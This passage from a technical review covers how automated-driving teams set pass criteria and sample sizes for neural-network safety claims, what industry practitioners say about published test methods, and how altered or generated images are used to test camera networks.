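The assumption that the sensors miss independently matters most. Suppose that one in twenty of the best sensor's misses coincides with a miss by another sensor. These coincidences alone make the vote fail with a probability of $5\times10^{-5}$ and raise the total failure probability to about $6\times10^{-5}$, more than five times the calculated value. The 1,000 trials could not have revealed this, because even if no two misses coincided, they would only show that coincidences occur in fewer than about 0.3% of trials. The hundredfold saving therefore comes from the independence assumption,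 which the team has to justify with engineering arguments such as different sensor principles and separate training data.

Werling and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that radar and lidar may both fail to distinguish a stationary object from its background, and that rain both shortens detection distances and lengthens braking distances. To address it, they use a Bayesian network, a graph that records which quantities influence which others, with a probability distribution for each. A simulation draws many random cases from this network. For the blocked lane, 100,000 cases gave $1.12\times10^{-6}$ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times the limit for all scenarios together. The engineers in the example responded by limiting the car's speed relative to traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

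That is a good result for the method, since it revealed an unsafe design before anyone drove it. But the stated margin of about 19% covers only the randomness of the simulation, and would be just as narrow if the graph left out an important common cause. The published figures are also illustrative, so outsiders can't compare BMW's predicted risk with how its cars have performed since.

### How many trials a claim needs

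Suppose the breakdown ends with a limit of one error in 10,000 encounters. If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no error in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, it takes about 47,400 trials. Showing that SMIRK meets its limit of 7% missed pedestrians would take only 42 pedestrians without a miss.

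A network that barely meets the limit will almost certainly fail such a test, so the team also needs to know how likely a good network is to pass.

| Errors allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

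A network twice as good as required fails the shortest test more than three times out of four. A team that expects its network to be only slightly better than the limit should plan a longer test that allows some errors.

The team has to choose the number of trials and allowed errors before testing starts. Suppose it plans 30,000 trials with no errors allowed, sees one error and carries on to 47,400. A network exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues explain that this kind of test can't be extended. After a failure, the team must start a new test, and it may have to modify the system first, depending on how severe the failure could have been. Sequential tests avoid such restarts by setting rules in advance for when to stop or continue as results arrive. However, they seldom reduce the minimum effort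 unless the team accepts that most good systems will fail.

The confidence level is also a choice, since ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe one. The standard's example uses 67%. By the formula above, raising this to 99% multiplies the test distance by 4.2. (Betschinske and colleagues give 4.6, which would fit a starting level of 63%.) Lowering the confidence level is the easiest way to shorten a test, but Betschinske and colleagues warn that others may see an unjustified reduction as negligence.

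All these figures assume independent trials, and video frames are not independent. If the network misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian a thirtieth of a second later. For clips of $m$ frames in which the errors of any two frames have correlation $\rho$, a common approximation for the number of independent frames is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

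With 30,000 frames in clips of 30 and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so the frames are equivalent to about 1,900 independent ones. If the network makes no errors on them, the team has shown an error rate below about 1 in 650. To support the original claim of 1 in 10,000, the team would need 465,000 error-free frames from 15,500 clips. This calculation also assumes that the clips are independent, and clips filmed by one car on the same street on the same afternoon are not.

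The correlation is hard to estimate, because a test without errors contains no information about how errors cluster. A team can estimate it from an earlier version of the network, or avoid needing it by counting each pedestrian encounter as one trial. Counting encounters is usually easier to defend. It also requires the team to define a missed encounter, for example as one with no stable detection by the time the car must brake.

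### Averages and weak data slices

A network can meet an overall limit and still perform badly on a data slice, a subset of the test data with a shared property. Suppose it misses one adult in 20,000 but one child in 400, and children make up 2% of encounters. The overall rate is

$$0.98\times\frac{1}{20{,}000} + 0.02\times\frac{1}{400} = 0.000099,$$

just under 1 in 10,000. The network passes although it misses children 50 times as often as adults.

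A separate limit for each slice would solve this, but it requires many more trials. A random sample of 30,000 encounters includes about 600 with children, and if the system misses none of them, the team can only claim a miss rate below 1 in 200 for children. To show 1 in 10,000, the team needs 30,000 encounters with children, which means filming 1.5 million random encounters or deliberately seeking out ones with children. With 12 slices that don't overlap, the total is 360,000 trials. If the team wants 95% confidence that all 12 claims hold together, a simple correction raises this to about 660,000.

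More slices also make it more likely that a good network will fail at least one test. A network with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000 in every slice has a 74% chance of passing each zero-error test, but less than a 3% chance of passing all 12.

Teams therefore can't apply the strictest limit to every combination of age, distance, light and clothing. They can instead distribute the tolerable risk, with strict limits for slices that are common or likely to end in severe injury and looser ones elsewhere. Werling and colleagues distribute it across scenarios and adjust the shares as data arrive. Applied to groups of people, however, this method allows poor detection of those the car rarely meets, such as wheelchair users, even though being rare in the data doesn't make any of them safer. A carmaker therefore also needs a minimum standard for detecting such groups, which it can't derive from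 the average risk alone.

Checking properties one at a time can miss a weak slice. In an example with simulated data, Werling and colleagues examined what affects the distance at which a sensor detects an obstacle. Changing one factor at a time in 100 runs, they found no significant effect of the obstacle's orientation. They then tested all 16 combinations of four factors in 96 runs and found that orientation did matter. The first runs missed this because they varied orientation only at low speed, where it has no effect in the formula used to generate the data. At high speed, its effect is large.

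### Why failures found by a search are not a failure rate

The 400 misses in 1,000 low-sun images can't go into any of these calculations if a search produced them, because the formulas assume a random sample of the situations the car will meet. Suppose a network fails only when a pedestrian in a pale coat stands directly below the sun, which happens in one encounter in 100,000. A search might take 600 runs to find this failure and use the other 400 to produce variations of it, giving a failure share of 40%. Another 1,000 runs producing such variations would raise the share to 70%, although the network hasn't changed.

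For the same reason, the bound of $3/n$ doesn't apply to a search that finds no failures. Importance sampling could correct the bias in principle, but Betschinske and colleagues found no publication that used it to justify a shorter road test, and they doubt that anyone can describe a whole route by a manageable set of probabilities. Some search methods, such as subset simulation, are designed to estimate probabilities, but they also need a realistic distribution of scenarios to start from.

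A more practical approach is to use the search to define a slice, then measure that slice separately. After finding the low-sun misses, the team could specify a range of sun heights and directions, draw new pedestrian encounters at random within it, and estimate the miss rate there. Multiplying this rate by the share of encounters that fall into the range gives the slice's contribution to the overall miss rate. The images have to be new because good results on the original 400 prove little once developers have retrained the network on them. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to validation data for the same reason.

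### Choosing the reference level

The ghost-braking example started from crash statistics, which have the advantage of already being rates. They describe average drivers, including tired and drunk ones, and they have to come from driving conditions that match the ODD. For motorway traffic jams, Werling and colleagues use illustrative figures of 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours of manual driving. They require the system's rate to be lower by a safety factor at every level of injury, an approach called positive risk balance.

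The UN's competent and careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver. It works well for a single scenario, where the team can ask whether such a driver would have seen the pedestrian and stopped. Answering that requires a driver model with a reaction time and a braking force, and the result depends heavily on both. However, the standard doesn't set an acceptable accident rate. A system that matches the careful driver in every tested scenario may still exceed a tolerable risk if the tests left out scenarios that are common on the road.

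A fixed rate is the easiest reference to compare across manufacturers. It can be derived from minimum endogenous mortality, the natural death rate of the healthiest age group, by allowing a new technology to add only a small fraction of that rate. Werling and colleagues allow a twentieth of 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year, or $2.5\times10^{-8}$ per hour for someone who drives 400 hours a year. That is two and a half times the death rate in their traffic-jam figures, so a system could meet the fixed rate and still be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces. On roads where people drive badly, the same rate could rule out a system that would save lives.

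A new international standard may add another fixed rate. It is to set quantitative indicators for AI safety in cars, and China's standardisation administration has approved the start of the project, according to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report of 8 September. Chinese and American experts jointly lead the work, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, cited a failure rate of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours as a key figure for automated driving. He added that developers must break this rate down further and distribute it among AI subsystems in different scenarios, the step that Werling and colleagues found missing.

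The report doesn't define an incident, so the meaning of its limit of one incident per 10,000 hours is unclear. If an incident meant a severe injury, the limit would be almost 670 times the rate in the traffic-jam example, so Li presumably meant a failure that rarely causes harm. To match the drivers in that example, no more than one such failure in about 670 could end in severe injury or death. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets the limit would take 30,000 hours without an incident, or 1.5 million km at an average of 50 km/h. The limit is per hour, so the error rate it allows per encounter depends on how many encounters the car has. If a car meets 20 pedestrians an hour for whom the network's answer matters, the limit allows one critical miss in 200,000 pedestrians, even if the camera network gets the entire allowance and the other subsystems get none.

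## Choosing methods that fit an industrial pipeline

A team that has set its pass criteria still has to choose its test methods. Researchers seldom try these methods inside a carmaker, so the best evidence on which ones fit comes from the people who would have to use them. Researchers have asked these people in several studies since 2017.

### What practitioners at Volvo Cars thought of published methods

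For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues asked practitioners at Volvo Cars for questions about testing an ADS before searching the literature. Four practitioners proposed 12 questions. Five practitioners, including only one of those four, then rated the importance of each question on a five-point scale.

| Question, shortened | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| How does the architecture (end-to-end or modular) affect the test strategy? | 4.4 |
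| How can we argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete? | 4.4 |
| How do we show that a simulator is credible and manage its gap to reality? | 4.2 |
| How do we adapt conventional methods, such as unit testing, to end-to-end systems? | 4.0 |
| How can we reuse safety evidence when models change quickly? | 3.8 |
| How do we test the quality of data? | 3.6 |
| How can we argue that testing of any ADS is complete? | 3.4 |
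| How do we define scenario-based testing systematically? | 3.4 |
| How do we handle an infinite number of possible scenarios? | 3.2 |
| Which coverage metrics can we use? | 3.2 |
| How do we cover the ODD and its rare situations well enough? | 2.8 |
| Which coverage figures define "enough testing" in closed-loop traffic? | 2.8 |

With five voters, one point from one person changes a mean by 0.2, so the question about simulators missed tying for first place by a single point.

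The researchers took up the two questions rated 4.4, both about end-to-end (single-network) systems. Their first search found little, so they widened it and kept 17 of the 1,389 papers it returned. Sixteen of these describe scenario generators, which only partly answer the question about architecture, because the practitioners had asked how their whole test strategy should change. The researchers found one paper on the question about completeness.

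The researchers condensed each paper into a one-sentence rule and presented the rules to 21 practitioners, including testers, system architects and function owners. The study included no trials of the methods, so the practitioners judged them only from the presentation.

| Type of method | Well received | Doubted or postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Search or constraints (8 papers) | CCTest: cases near the safety limit show best how systems differ. EpiTESTER: finds critical cases in a growing scenario database. OSG: uses real traffic data and controls the level of risk. CoCoMagic: suits comparisons between software versions. SuS&ApMCMC: the company already uses similar techniques, but struggles with the number of parameters | AutoFuzz: promising, but engineers can't fully query or modify many of the company's scenarios, which are recordings. Driving in Corner Case: complex, with several stages.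 STCLocker: deadlocks between automated vehicles matter less than collisions |
| Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error (4) | MARL-OT: the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, as the company wants in its own tests. Suicidal Pedestrian: could enrich the scenario set later | MORLOT: scenarios hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic. MOEQT: doubtful realism and choice of requirements |
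| Generative models, which synthesise images or video (2) | CADiffusion: engineers control what changes and can disturb the camera alone | SafeMVDrive: promising, but has many components and would take much work to integrate |
| Adversarial changes to images (2) | Driving into Danger: its printed shirts resemble clothing problems the company has seen | UniAda: its pixel patterns may not match anything a camera records |
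| Completeness of testing (1) | SAFR-AV: matches the company's own coverage-driven tests with real data | Nobody knows what coverage to aim for |

The practitioners judged methods of the same type differently. Both adversarial methods look for changes that mislead a driving network, but one puts the change on a pedestrian's shirt and the other spreads it over the pixels of a video. The practitioners found the shirt method highly relevant because they had seen clothing blend into the background and hide a pedestrian from the system. A team that ruled out all adversarial methods would lose this useful test. Approving all reinforcement learning methods would also leave its engineers with scenarios they can't interpret.

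The objection to AutoFuzz has more to do with the company than with the method. Engineers can replay a recording of a crossing pedestrian to a new network, but to make the pedestrian start half a second later, they must first rebuild the scene in a simulator. Researchers mostly start with scenes they can already adjust. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a literature review, reports 157 studies that generate test cases in simulation and 63 that use recorded or replayed ones.

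SAFR-AV, the one method aimed at completeness, starts from a skill such as changing lanes, retrieves recordings of it, learns how speeds and distances vary together, and generates plausible variations. The practitioners liked this, but it remained unclear what coverage to aim for, how much is achievable, how to measure it, and what it implies about safety.

All of this comes from one company. The researchers warn that the practitioners' standards may have shifted as they heard about the papers one after another. The search also excluded methods that don't explicitly address end-to-end systems. A team with a separate pedestrian detector, as in SMIRK, can use the practitioners' reasons but will have to look beyond these 17 papers for methods.

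### How nine companies decide that testing is enough

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries. They sorted the problems they heard about into 13 challenges in four groups:

- Scenarios: incomplete coverage, unrealistic generated scenarios, and databases that lack the variety of real traffic.
- Fidelity: the gap between simulation and reality, the difficulty of testing perception, and networks that behave differently once they run in the vehicle.
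- Execution: unstable systems, failures that nobody can reproduce, vehicle logs that are hard to retrieve, and too little time and equipment.
- Assurance: unclear acceptance criteria, weak safety arguments for learned components, and no public benchmarks for comparing companies.

The interviewees had partial remedies for many of these problems, but they knew of no generally effective way to handle irreproducible failures, set acceptance criteria or make safety arguments. They also had no established way to tell when coverage or realism is good enough. Scenario generators, which dominate the research that Volvo Cars looked at, mainly help with the problems that already have partial remedies.

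These companies have no single rule for when to stop testing. Teams compare results with requirements they set before the campaign, look at performance and coverage figures, and rely on engineering experience when the stopping point is unclear. Two interviewees said time and resources also affect how much a team tests. Before a release, some companies drive the car for a planned mileage and check that it keeps behaving as expected. One interviewee treated certification scenarios as the minimum and human driving statistics as the higher standard. Another described structured safety arguments but still found "safe enough" hard to define.

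From the interviews, the researchers built a framework of six stages. A team

1. states the safety claim and the evidence it needs,
2. maintains a set of scenarios, noting the source and purpose of each,
3. assigns the scenarios to suitable test environments,
4. checks the evidence before moving on,
5. builds the safety argument and decides whether to release the system, restrict its ODD or test further, and
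6. feeds data from operation back into the tests.

No industrial project has yet evaluated the whole framework. Its first stage is still a sensible place to start when choosing a method, because a team that starts with an attractive tool may get results that don't support any claim it needs to make.

The sample is small, and seven of the nine interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts. All the data is self-reported. Two interviewees work for unnamed Swedish vehicle manufacturers, so the study may overlap with the one at Volvo Cars.

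### What has changed since 2017

The earlier surveys asked different people different questions, so small differences between their percentages mean little. Some complaints nevertheless recur throughout.

In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues reported on six workshops with Swedish automotive partners and a survey from the summer of 2017. Of 49 respondents, 29 rated robustness an extremely important challenge, and only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared to validate safety-critical machine learning. Respondents considered simulated test cases the most promising remedy. Workshop participants asked what complete test coverage means for a DNN and which accuracy measure should be the target. They also complained of relying on too many immature internal tools. The survey used a convenience sample, and only 20 respondents worked mainly in the automotive industry.

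For *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), Lou, Deng and colleagues interviewed developers at 10 companies and surveyed 100 people. Among survey respondents, 68% rated better data-labelling tools as important or very important, compared with 63% for finding corner cases (rare, difficult situations), 51% for tools for building scenarios and 48% for faster testing. One interviewee's team didn't discover that its system struggled to detect lane markings at sunset until the system was on Californian motorways. The survey's response rate was about 5%, and 54 respondents worked in research institutes, while seven worked at traditional carmakers.

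Also in 2022, Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues interviewed 13 experts, ten of them from industry, for *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles*. The experts lacked a criterion for ending tests, and one knew of no vendor willing to guarantee that its simulator could replace tests with real vehicles. Eleven of the 13 mentioned that it is hard to bring about the situation they want to test, because an automated car may avoid it. One author carried out and analysed all the interviews, so the list of challenges partly reflects one person's reading.

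Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, collected 100 usable responses, 59 of them from research institutes, and identified seven demands:

- more varied corner cases (59% of follow-up answers),
- a smaller gap between simulation and reality (51%),
- more comprehensive test criteria (30%),
- better defences against attacks (26%),
- better cooperation between different makers' models when vehicles share data,
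- more accurate test cases from language models, and
- more reliable combination of text, images and other sensor data in large AI models.

The four percentages presumably count answers rather than people, since they correspond to 73 answers and only 27 people took part in the follow-up. Of those who brought up attacks, 84% were academics, which suggests that a paper's emphasis on attacks is a poor guide to what industry wants.

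End-to-end systems have changed the most. None of the ten developers interviewed by Lou and colleagues worked on them, but Volvo Cars put them at the top of its list in 2026. Shared tools have improved too. Practitioners at Volvo Cars wanted a common framework for comparing methods, and *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) provides part of one. It connects 12 driving systems and five test methods to CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator. The team has published demonstrations so far and plans to compare the methods systematically later.

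There has been little progress since the Swedish workshops on deciding when to stop testing. The demand for corner cases has also persisted, although Lou and colleagues found in 2022 that researchers paid more attention to it than to any of the other needs. Judging by the reactions at Volvo Cars, this is probably because some of the many existing generators produce cases that engineers don't find credible, while others need scenarios the company can't modify.

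### A checklist for importing a method

Once the team has written down the claim it wants to support, it can put eight questions to each candidate method.

1. **Does it need the network's weights?** Some methods calculate from the weights which change to an image will do the most damage. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 60% of those testing single modules and 90% of those testing whole systems used black-box methods, which need only inputs and outputs. None of the 20 respondents who worked on end-to-end systems reported using full internal access. If a method does need weights that the supplier withholds, the two companies should settle who will run it before they sign the contract.

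2. **What input does it take?** A method that moves pedestrians around needs adjustable scenarios, and recordings won't do. A shared file format solves only part of the problem, because, as an expert told Beringhoff and colleagues, different tools interpret OpenSCENARIO, a standard format for describing scenarios, in different ways. The team should run one scenario in both tools and compare the movements. Lou and colleagues add that a change to one sensor's data requires matching changes to the others. In a brake like SMIRK, a pedestrian added only to the camera image would have no radar echo, so the software would never pass the image to the network.

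3. **How long does a campaign take, and how often must the team repeat it?** The closed-loop study by Ul Haq and colleagues took about half an hour per scenario. At that rate, a search with 5,000 runs needs 2,500 hours. Twenty simulators in parallel would finish in just over five days, since Cheng and colleagues found that throughput grows almost in proportion to their number. A single hardware-in-the-loop rig running in real time would need more than three months, and a new version of the network could make the team start again.

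4. **Can engineers control realism?** They need to be able to set limits on quantities such as walking speed or the height of the sun, so that the search stays inside the ODD. An interviewee in the nine-company study warned that optimisation can drift towards scenarios that don't represent real driving. The team should fix the limits before the search, or it will be tempted to call every awkward failure unrealistic afterwards.

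5. **Can an engineer read the output and repeat the test?** "Pedestrian at 35 metres, sun 8 degrees above the horizon" points to a cause and to a requirement. A collision count does neither. One respondent told Liao and colleagues that system-level tests give results easily but make it "hard to find what part went wrong". The output should also include the settings and software versions needed to run the test again, given that irreproducible failures were one of the problems without a good remedy.

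6. **Does it fit the existing tools?** Practitioners at Volvo Cars hesitated over methods that chain several models together, even when they liked the idea. Every component needs an interface, an owner and some argument that its errors won't distort the results. Older tools cause trouble as well. Test cases for hardware rigs traditionally describe electrical signals, while scenarios describe traffic, and an expert interviewed by Beringhoff and colleagues was stuck on how to link the two.

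7. **Who will maintain it?** Cheng and colleagues give the example of AVFuzzer and BehAVExplor, two search methods built on the LGSVL simulator, which its developers have since discontinued. A vehicle project can easily outlast a research tool. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, propose scoring methods on whether the code is available, whether it runs and whether its authors have documented the software environment. A practical test is to install the tool on a clean computer and reproduce one published result. If that fails, the team should budget for writing the method anew.

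8. **Does the licence allow commercial use?** Code, trained models and training data may each have their own terms, and a public repository without a licence doesn't give a company permission to use what is in it. The licence printed on a paper normally covers only the text. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends recording the licence of each method together with the availability of its code and trained model. It also separates methods that others can only run from those they can retrain, which matters if the carmaker wants to adapt a generator to its own camera.

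The team shouldn't add the answers up into a score, because an unsuitable licence, missing weights or uncontrollable realism can rule a method out, while a clumsy file format only costs money. It makes sense to check the licence and the weights first, which takes a few emails, and to measure run time later in a pilot.

### Two methods for one emergency brake

UniAda and CCTest are useful to compare because neither is better on every point. Suppose a carmaker wants to test the hypothetical pedestrian brake, and a supplier provides the camera network without its weights. The carmaker has many recordings and a closed-loop simulator with a few adjustable scenarios.

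| Question | UniAda | CCTest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required, so the supplier must cooperate | Not required |
| Input | Recorded video, which the carmaker has | Adjustable positions and speeds, so engineers must build more scenarios |
| Run time | Calculation on recorded frames, with no driving simulation | One simulation for each calculated case |
| Realism | Pixel pattern with no known physical cause | Limits derived from braking and acceleration |
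| Output | A pattern that engineers can't trace to light, weather or clothing | Distances and speeds that a proving ground can reproduce |
| Tools | Separate machine-learning code | Simulator connected to the carmaker's braking software |
| Maintenance | Someone must adapt it to each new network | The team can program and maintain the calculation itself |
| Licence | Check the code before use | Little risk if the team writes its own code, patents aside |
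| Decision | Leave out of the SOTIF tests; offer it to the security team | Adapt it to pedestrians and run a pilot |

UniAda fits the carmaker's data better, but simply counting advantages would be misleading. The carmaker would need the weights from the supplier, and someone would have to redesign UniAda's objective for a pedestrian detector, because its pattern is meant to disturb steering and acceleration. Even then, the practitioners' doubt about realism would remain until an engineer linked the pattern to a real effect on this camera.

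CCTest calculates the hardest situations that a car can still handle and then checks whether it does. Its published cases concern merging, giving way and traffic lights, so the team has to work out the equivalent for a pedestrian. For a car travelling at speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before the brakes act and a deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car needs about 16 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time. At 40 metres, even a network that is slow to recognise the pedestrian leaves enough room to stop. The informative tests have the pedestrian step out just beyond 16 metres, because each extra tenth of a second that the network takes to recognise the pedestrian adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance and can determine whether the car stops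 in time.

The calculation doesn't include light, so it can't explain the 400 low-sun misses on its own. The team can measure the effect of light by repeating each case with the sun overhead and then low behind the pedestrian, and finding the shortest distance at which the car still stops. If that distance is 17 metres in good light and 24 metres in glare, the network takes about half a second longer in glare. An engineer can compare that delay with a requirement, provided the simulator reproduces glare as the real camera would record it.

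## Testing the network with altered and generated images

Offline tests on altered or generated images give a team a first idea of how glare or fog affects a camera-based neural network. They are cheap, but each image must be one the camera could produce, and the tester must know the right answer for it. Much of the research has focused more on making the network fail than on meeting these two conditions.

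### Finding errors without labels

A newly generated image has no label to check a network's output against. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gets around this by comparing several networks trained for the same task. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is likely to be wrong. DeepXplore uses the networks' weights to calculate changes to an image that increase the disagreement. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. Across 15 networks for various tasks, DeepXplore found an average of one error-causing input per second on a laptop.

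Comparing networks can't reveal a mistake that they all share, which is a real risk if they were trained on the same data. A carmaker also rarely has several networks for one camera, let alone all their weights.

Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017) needed only one network at a time for their tool, DeepTest. It relies on metamorphic relations, rules about how the output should respond to a known change in the input. Adding rain to a photograph of a bend, for example, should leave the steering angle nearly unchanged. DeepTest reports an error unless

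$$(\hat\theta-\theta_t)^2 \le \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the human driver's steering angle, $\theta_t$ is the network's angle for the altered image, and $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images. The tester chooses the tolerance $\lambda$.

The choice of $\lambda$ largely determines the result. For three steering networks, DeepTest reported 9,018 errors in artificial fog with $\lambda=1$, 4,448 with $\lambda=5$ and 2,801 with $\lambda=10$. For rain, the count fell from 6,133 to 741 and then to 63. The tolerance grows with the network's own error, so a less accurate network is tested less strictly. If the published errors use the same scale as the outputs, on which 1 stands for 25 degrees, $\lambda=5$ allowed the Rambo network to be 12.5 degrees off and the less accurate Epoch network almost 18. A carmaker should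 instead derive the tolerance from the vehicle requirement, for example from how far the car may drift in its lane.

For simple changes such as rotation and blur, Tian and colleagues counted errors only if the network's average error stayed close to its original level. This rule excludes large rotations, for which nobody knows the right steering angle. It also excludes any change that the network consistently handles badly, even though such a weakness may be the most important finding of the test campaign.

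### Neuron coverage and what came after it

Both tools also try to activate as many neurons as possible. A neuron is one of the small computing units that make up a network, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test:

$$\mathrm{NC}=\frac{\text{neurons activated by at least one test}}{\text{all neurons}}.$$

Since one image can run nearly all of a network's code, Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons that test inputs activate, instead of code coverage. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input activated less than 10% of the neurons. DeepXplore's inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. Tian and colleagues found that different image changes activate different neurons. They also found that coverage correlated with steering angle, strongly in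 one network (0.78) but only weakly in the other two (about −0.1).

These results show that neuron coverage reflects some of the variety in a test set, but not that tests with higher coverage expose more faults. The scale is also hard to interpret. Coverage of one part of Rambo reached 97% with 100 ordinary images, so further tests could barely raise it, while coverage of Epoch was 51% even after a search designed to increase it.

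*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended an earlier critical study, using four datasets and nine networks. Tests designed to increase neuron coverage found fewer failures than attacks that used the network's weights to calculate harmful pixel changes. Retraining on inputs that had raised coverage produced no better networks than retraining on inputs that had not. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had reported a similar finding.

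Yang and colleagues measured quality mainly by resistance to adversarial images, so their results don't rule out that neuron coverage helps find weaknesses in how a network handles fog. A team that wants to present coverage as safety evidence would have to show that it does. Yang and colleagues also found that retraining on failures from one kind of method did not repair the failures found by the other, so a network that has learned to cope with one generator's images still needs tests from another.

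Researchers have since proposed many other measures of test adequacy, or how thoroughly a set of tests examines a network. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) combines several of them in one tool.

| Measure | What it captures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise adequacy | How much the network's internal activity differs from its activity on training data | Access to the network's internals and the training data |
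| Input distribution coverage | How many combinations of learned image features the tests include | A separate model trained to represent images |
| Boundary coverage | How well the tests cover the borders between the network's classes | A search for those borders |
| Mutation score | The share of deliberately damaged networks that the tests can tell from the original | Many damaged or retrained copies |

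None of these measures has become the accepted successor to neuron coverage. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) reports that, as far as its authors knew, researchers had studied surprise coverage only on data from adversarial attacks. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure based on how widely neuron outputs vary. Adding tests can lower its value. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's inventors address this by updating the value only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. The measure also has no upper limit, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

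Adequacy measures are still useful for comparing two test sets or choosing which images to label first. The mutation score probably comes closest to addressing an assessor's concern, because it measures whether the tests would detect a worse network. But practical obstacles remain. Kao and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners complained of incompatible workflows, poor integration and missing code, and their own tool supports only networks built with the Keras library.

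### Families of alterations and their severity

*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) collects 38 types of image alteration from 20 sources and sorts them into eight families. The table adds conditions in a car that could have a similar effect.

| Family | Examples | Possible cause in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random bright and dark pixels, JPEG artefacts | Sensor electronics, compression |
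| Blur | Defocus, motion blur | Poor focus, movement |
| Weather | Fog, snow, brightness, contrast | Weather and light |
| Distortion | Pixelation, blending of two image regions | Mostly none |
| Geometric change | Shifting, scaling, rotation | Misaligned camera |
| Graphic patterns | Black patches, zigzag lines | Dirt on the lens, for the patches |
| Colour and tone | Swapped colours, greyscale | Faulty colour processing |
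| Generative change | Restyling by a trained model | Depends on the model |

The researchers dropped five types of image alteration because they produced unsuitable images, such as upside-down roads. They also dropped zoom blur because it took too long to compute in a running simulation. For each of the remaining 32, they increased the severity until they could no longer understand the scene, took the last level before that point as the maximum, and divided the range up to it into five equal steps. This keeps the images recognisable, but level 3 fog and level 3 noise share only their position on a scale. The levels are not tied to physical quantities, such as visibility in metres for fog or sensor temperature for noise.

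The benchmark covers two tasks. SegFormer assigns each pixel to a class such as road or vehicle, and is scored from 0 to 1 on how closely its areas overlap the correct ones. DAVE-2 steers and controls speed in a closed loop. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained it for the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators and ran each alteration on ten roads at all five levels, which made 50 drives per alteration in each simulator.

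| Alteration | SegFormer, average overlap | SegFormer, worst level | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | – | 100% | 100% |
| Random bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 0.21 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.29 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 0.56 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.65 | 90% | 52% |

A ranking of alterations by harm doesn't carry over from one network or simulator to another. Artificial snow hardly affected SegFormer and the Donkey Car version of DAVE-2, yet it stopped the Udacity version from finishing 35 of its 50 drives. A team can take the list of alterations from the benchmark but has to measure their effects on its own network.

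Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained both networks with altered images and tested them in simulated weather. SegFormer's overlap rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain. DAVE-2's success rate in fog rose from 14% to 57%, although its steering became less smooth in most conditions. The alterations may not account for all of these large gains, because the retraining also added new roads and the researchers didn't retrain a network on those roads without alterations for comparison. The altered images apparently included artificial fog too, so simulated fog wasn't an entirely new condition for the retrained networks.

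### Images generated from a requirement

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates test images from requirements of the form "if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane, then the network shall not accelerate". The "if" part describes the images to generate, and the "then" part is the test oracle. Generating images can produce scenes that are hard to create by altering a photograph, such as one with a car in the next lane.

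The method first labels existing images with the terms used in the requirement, such as "within 10 metres". It uses the images that meet the condition to fine-tune a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by text. Fine-tuning took about 80 minutes per driving requirement on one high-end graphics processor. The tester then generates as many images as needed and checks the network's output for each. Unlike DeepXplore, the method doesn't need the weights of the network under test.

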